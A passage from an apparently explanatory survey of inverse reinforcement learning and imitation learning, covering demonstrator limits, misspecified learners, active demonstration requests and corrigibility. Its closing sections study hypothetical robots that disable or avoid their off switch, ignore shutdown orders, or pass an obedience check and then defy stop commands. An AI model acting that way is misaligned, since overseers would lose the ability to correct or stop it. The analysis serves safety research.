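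Two further theorems give conditions under which every reward in the set makes the true optimal policy nearly optimal. The first requires some mixture of the demonstrators to behave much like the optimal policy and to have a low average limit. The second requires, for every seriously wrong reward, a demonstrator who rules it out and whose declared limit is close to their actual loss under a correct reward. It does not require any demonstrator or mixture to be close to optimal. Both theorems assume that no limit is too low, since that could exclude the true reward.

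Kim and colleagues compared the method with maximum entropy IRL on 20 × 20 grids with 20 shortcut portals. They measured how much value the true optimal policy loses under the inferred reward, where 0 is best.

| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with one demonstrator | Loss with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
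| Each knows a different single portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second pair of rows is more impressive because none of the demonstrators was close to optimal. Maximum entropy IRL tends to reward whatever the demonstrators did often, and most of them walked past most of the portals. A reward that is equal everywhere would also score 0 on this measure, but the comparison with a baseline policy guards against choosing such a reward.

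In a second test, a small language model learned to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and the other four incorrectly. When trained on one demonstrator, the model preferred a correct answer to one with an error 64 per cent of the time, and when trained on all five, it did so 75 per cent of the time. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32 per cent, worse than guessing.

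The declared limits are normative assumptions that the demonstrations cannot confirm. Kim and colleagues suggest that a designer who doesn't know the limits start with generous ones and tighten them while monitoring performance on held-out data. The method also depends on demonstrators having different weaknesses. If they all overlook the same portal, their behaviour gives no evidence that it is useful.

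## What the methods assume about the learner

A learner with an accurate model of the expert can still fail if it doesn't know how its environment works, can't act as the expert does, or has a prior that rules out the expert's real goal. The outcome also depends on whether it responds to any remaining uncertainty by asking for more demonstrations, letting a person overrule it, or simply acting.

### Knowing the environment

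Many Bayesian IRL methods take the transition probabilities as given, and even perfect knowledge of the reward cannot replace them. Viano and colleagues prove this with two-step tasks in which the learner knows the reward function exactly but does not know which actions lead to which states. The learner can try actions and ask the expert what to do, but it has to find the right action separately for each starting state, so in the worst case it still needs on the order of |S|/ε episodes to come within ε of the expert's value. For 1,000 states and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10,000 episodes.

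### When the learner cannot act as the expert does

The standard theory of cloning also assumes that some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is often false. A self-driving car perceives the road differently from a human driver, and a humanoid robot's joints do not match a person's.

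Jia and colleagues proved a lower bound for learners of this kind. With a horizon of H steps, some problems have up to 2^H candidate policies, and finding a good one takes about as many queries as there are candidates, even if the expert reveals its Q-values. At 30 steps, that can be a billion queries. A method called STILE needs few demonstrations to find a policy nearly as close to the expert as the class allows, but it compares every pair of policies, which means 500 billion pairs for a million policies.

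Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add a condition. The learner does not have to match the expert's actions, but it must be able to make most of the improvements that are available in the states the expert visits. Let ε_Π be the largest average improvement per state that its policies miss, over all current policies and candidate rewards. Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between finding a reward that separates the expert from the learner and training the policy on that reward. With unlimited expert data, it loses at most

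Hε_Π + H²ε + H√( ln|R| / n ),

where ε is the error of the policy training, |R| is the number of candidate rewards and n is the number of rounds. More training reduces the last two terms but not the first. With 100 steps and ε_Π = 0.05, the first term is 5. The paper treats any constant ε_Π as acceptable, but rewards are at most 1 per step, so no policy can lose more than H. The bound is therefore informative only if ε_Π is well below 1.

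GUITAR also needs a simulator that can start practice episodes from chosen states. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze in which the expert's route was blocked for the learner. Starting practice from the expert's states did not help. GUITAR solved the maze by starting from recorded states of another policy, which had taken a route the learner could follow. No other interactive method in the test succeeded.

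Another way to ask less of the learner is to have it represent the expert's Q-values instead of the expert's policy. This can be much easier, because many different policies may be equally good. An expert who chooses arbitrarily between two equivalent doors in each of 100 rooms could follow any of 2^100 policies, all with the same Q-values. Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, uses this as follows:

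1. Run the policy learned so far up to time step h, and ask the expert which action it would take there.
2. Among the candidate Q-functions, find the one under which the expert's actions beat the learner's by the most.
3. Raise the learner's probability of actions that have high values under this Q-function, and return to step 2.
4. After enough repetitions, average the resulting policies and move on to the next time step.

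The number of expert queries grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate Q-functions and does not depend on the number of states. In the basic version, halving the permitted loss multiplies the bound on queries by 16.

OVI works only because it can query the expert. Suppose actions a and b are equally good in the first state, and the expert always takes a. Action b leads to a state where one action is worth 1 and the other 0, and the recordings do not show which is better. A learner that chooses by Q-values alone takes b half the time and then has to guess, so it loses 0.25 on average, however many recordings it has. A single query in that state would reveal the better action. The table summarises what Viano and colleagues prove for tasks with more than one step, where "enough" means that the amount of data needed in the worst case does not grow with the number of states.

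| What the learner can represent | Recordings only | Queries to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | Not enough | Not enough |
| The expert's Q-values | Not enough | Enough, with OVI |
| The expert's policy | Enough, with cloning | Enough, with DAgger |

Experiments on four control tasks also compared OVI with cloning and DAgger. The expert was a neural network with 64 units in each hidden layer, and the learners had between 2 and 64. Cloning and DAgger did well at full size but got worse as the network shrank, while OVI had the best results overall and still performed well with two units per layer. The experiments used a simplified OVI that learns one policy for all time steps, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

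### When the prior excludes the truth

Choosing a set of candidate rewards or Q-functions amounts to giving everything outside it zero prior probability. Under Bayes' rule, that probability stays zero whatever the expert does.

In the two-action example, suppose that β = 1 and the designer is certain that b is better. The designer allows only two rewards, one that makes b better by 0.5 and one that makes it better by 1, and considers them equally likely. The expert actually prefers a by 1.10 and chooses it three times out of four.

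| | b better by 0.5 | b better by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Posterior after 4 demonstrations | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Posterior after 40 demonstrations | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |

The learner becomes almost certain of the less wrong of its permitted rewards. Its posterior narrows just as it would around a correct answer, so the narrowing does not reveal the error. The posterior compares only the permitted rewards, which do not include the expert's real one. After 40 demonstrations, the data are about 96,000 times as probable under the real reward as under the one the learner considers most likely.

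One check suggested by that ratio is to compare the best permitted reward with a model that doesn't depend on the list, such as the observed action frequencies. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, build a similar check into the inference. In their example, a person pushes a robot's arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate rewards involves the distance to the table. The robot infers β together with the reward. If no candidate makes the person's actions look sensible, the most probable β is low, and the robot treats the input as uninformative.

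In the two-action example, suppose the learner initially assigns equal probability to β = 0 and β = 1. After 40 demonstrations, it assigns β = 0 a probability of 99.9 per cent, and its belief about the two rewards returns to roughly even. It no longer favours the wrong reward, but it has not learned that the expert prefers a. The learner also cannot tell from a low β whether a reward is missing or the expert acts at random.

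Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with seven joints, using both demonstrations and physical corrections. They acknowledge that a rich set of candidates can usually explain any single input fairly well, so the robot may mistake a goal missing from the set for slight noise. It would need many varied inputs before every candidate failed to explain some of them. No such check can detect an error that leaves behaviour unchanged, such as a wrong belief about r(a) + r(b).

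Some exclusions do little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert whose true reward does not explain its behaviour exactly, although a nearby permitted reward does in every environment. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour, apart from the usual estimation error. An expert whose β differs from the one the learner assumes is one such case, if the rescaled reward is permitted. If the expert has β = 3 and prefers a by 1, a learner that assumes β = 1 needs a gap of 3 to explain the same behaviour, but rewards between −1 and 1 allow a gap of at most 2.

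### Choosing which demonstrations to request

A learner that tracks its uncertainty can request demonstrations that would reduce it. The situation in which the expert demonstrates matters because one action may suit several goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that this ambiguity limits what a learner can infer from one action, even if the expert is perfect. Suppose the true goal makes only one action optimal, while a rival goal makes that action and one other equally good. If the learner initially considers the two goals equally likely, seeing the shared action raises the probability of the true goal only to two thirds.

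In active IRL, the learner picks a starting state and the expert demonstrates from there. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2025) introduced PAC-EIG, a criterion for choosing that state. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the aim is a policy that, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, loses less than ε compared with the optimal policy. EIG stands for expected information gain, the amount by which a demonstration is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty about some quantity.

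The quantity must be chosen with care. Suppose the learner's current action is worth 0, and two others are worth 50 and −100, but it doesn't know which is which. Its loss is certainly 50, so a criterion based on uncertainty about the total loss would see nothing to learn. PAC-EIG instead compares the current action with each alternative a separately:

loss relative to a = max( 0, Q∗(s, a) − Q∗(s, π(s)) ).

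For each of the two alternatives this is either 50 or 0, so the uncertainty is visible. The method sorts each loss into one of three categories: zero, below (1 − γ)ε, or larger. If E stands for all these categories together, the score of a starting state is

H(E) − average of H(E | new demonstration),

where H is the entropy. The learner estimates this score from samples of Q-values and requests a demonstration from the state with the highest score.

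For example, suppose one of two actions is better by 2, each is equally likely to be the better one, and β = 1. The expert picks the better action with probability 0.88, so observing one choice provides 0.47 of the 1 bit needed to identify it. An earlier criterion, by Kweon and colleagues, selects the state where the expert's next action is hardest to predict. In a test grid with a "jail" that the agent could not leave, all five actions in the jail were equivalent, so the expert's choice there was as unpredictable as possible but revealed nothing. The learner using this criterion kept querying the jail indefinitely. With PAC-EIG, the learner found an optimal policy within ten requests in all 16 runs.

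The paper also proves that PAC-EIG cannot get stuck in this way:

1. If no policy meets the standard yet, then in some state the learner's action has a probability of at least δ/|S| of losing (1 − γ)ε or more.
2. While it is learning, the learner takes the action most likely to be optimal, so that action is right with probability at least 1/|A|. The expert would behave differently in the two cases, so a demonstration there is informative.
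3. The information gained is at least δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|). The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so it must eventually meet the standard.

Dividing the largest possible initial uncertainty by this minimum gain bounds the expected number of requests:

4 ln 3 · |A|³(|A| − 1)⁴|S|² / ( δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² ).

The bound is very loose. For a test grid with 100 states, five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about nine trillion requests. In the experiment, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the standard after about 50 requests, each for a single action. The unweighted version, which the theorem covers, did about as well as two other criteria in the same experiment. On an 8 × 8 grid where every state was an equally likely start, an older criterion by Brown and colleagues roughly matched the new ones.

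In these tests the learner knew the transitions and β, and its prior matched how the researchers generated the unknown rewards. The guarantee depends on such conditions because it refers to the learner's own posterior. With the restricted prior from the two-action example, always choosing b is optimal under both permitted rewards. The learner therefore meets the standard before requesting any demonstrations, and every possible request scores zero. It would never collect the demonstrations that could reveal its mistake and would lose 1.10 on every decision.

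### Uncertainty as a reason to accept correction

Uncertainty about the reward may also affect whether a machine lets people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to permit it or switch the robot off.

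A rational human permits the action only when U is at least 0, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between this and its best alternative:

Δ = E[ max(U, 0) ] − max( E[U], 0 ).

The robot's gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The gain comes from the information in the human's decision. If people pressed the switch at random, their decision would carry no information, and waiting would never be the better choice.

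Suppose the robot believes that U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The table compares this robot with one whose prior excludes −20.

| What the robot expects from | Bad outcome has probability 0.2 | Prior excludes bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | 4 | 10 |
| Switching itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting for a human who never errs | 8 | 10 |
| Waiting for a human who errs 1 per cent of the time | 7.88 | 9.9 |

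The uncertain robot waits, and would still wait if the human made mistakes almost a third of the time. The certain robot is indifferent between waiting and disabling the switch if the human never errs, and disables the switch if there is any chance of an error. If U is really −20, the human then loses 20, whereas waiting with a 1 per cent error rate would have lost 0.2 on average. At that error rate, the robot prefers waiting if it gives the bad outcome a probability of more than about 0.5 per cent.

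The robot's incentive to wait shrinks as it learns. If its belief about U is Gaussian with mean 1 and the human is rational, waiting is worth an extra 0.40 when the standard deviation is 2, 0.083 when it is 1, and 0.004 when it is 0.5. A learner with many demonstrations may therefore have little reason to wait, even if its posterior has narrowed around the wrong value.

Making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants would strengthen its incentive to leave the off switch alone, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it also makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. In some cases a robot should not defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of when to stop it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the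 analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the human send messages about their preferences, and again find that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that its model makes an important simplification by treating the human's decision as the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U in some other way, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

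### When the model is wrong

The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that an off switch is needed most when those beliefs are wrong. CIRL, or cooperative IRL, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

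A faulty robot expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever θ is, so learning about θ will not change its choice. In 5 per cent of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. Averaged over all games, this is a loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the human can gain at best. Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by ignoring it.

If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situations where the switch works if it can. Carey also considers compensating the robot for the reward it would lose by shutting down. This works if the robot loses a little reward by avoiding the switch, but not if it gains a little.

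Carey notes that a wrong prior causes the same trouble as a wrong reward function. To be safe, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is not computationally feasible. Carey prefers a small, verified shutdown module that works even if the prior is wrong, in a robot that has no incentive to remove it. The paper does not show how to build such a robot. Its examples are consistent with the theorem about the off-switch game, but they show how strong the theorem's assumptions about the prior are.

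### Obedience and what the learner leaves out

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that learns its reward from a human's orders and may disobey them. They prove that if the robot's model is correct, acting on the posterior mean reward is on average at least as good as obeying every order. The two policies coincide only if the human is perfectly rational.

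Suppose the four choices in the two-action example were orders, and the human now orders b. Orders for a still lead three to two, so a learner with a symmetric prior does a. This is right if the latest order was a slip, but wrong if the human has noticed something new about a. An informative prior can override even the first order. If the prior favours b by 2, with a variance of 1 for each reward and β = 1, an order for a leaves b ahead by about 0.7. A maximum likelihood learner, which has no prior, obeys a first order whenever some permitted reward makes that order optimal.

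In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave this maximum likelihood learner the wrong list of reward features. When the list included irrelevant extra features, the learner obeyed more often than it would have with the right list and still did better than a blindly obedient robot. When the list was missing features, it obeyed too little and could do worse than the blindly obedient robot. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

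They also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys the first few orders unconditionally, and for each one it works out whether it would have obeyed on the evidence of that order alone. If it often would not have, its list of features is probably incomplete, so it keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when the list was complete.

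Carey describes an error that this check would miss. Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot performs the bad one whenever it selects that action. The human keeps ordering the good action, so the robot's predictions appear perfect and it passes the check. From then on, it performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would ignore every later order to stop.
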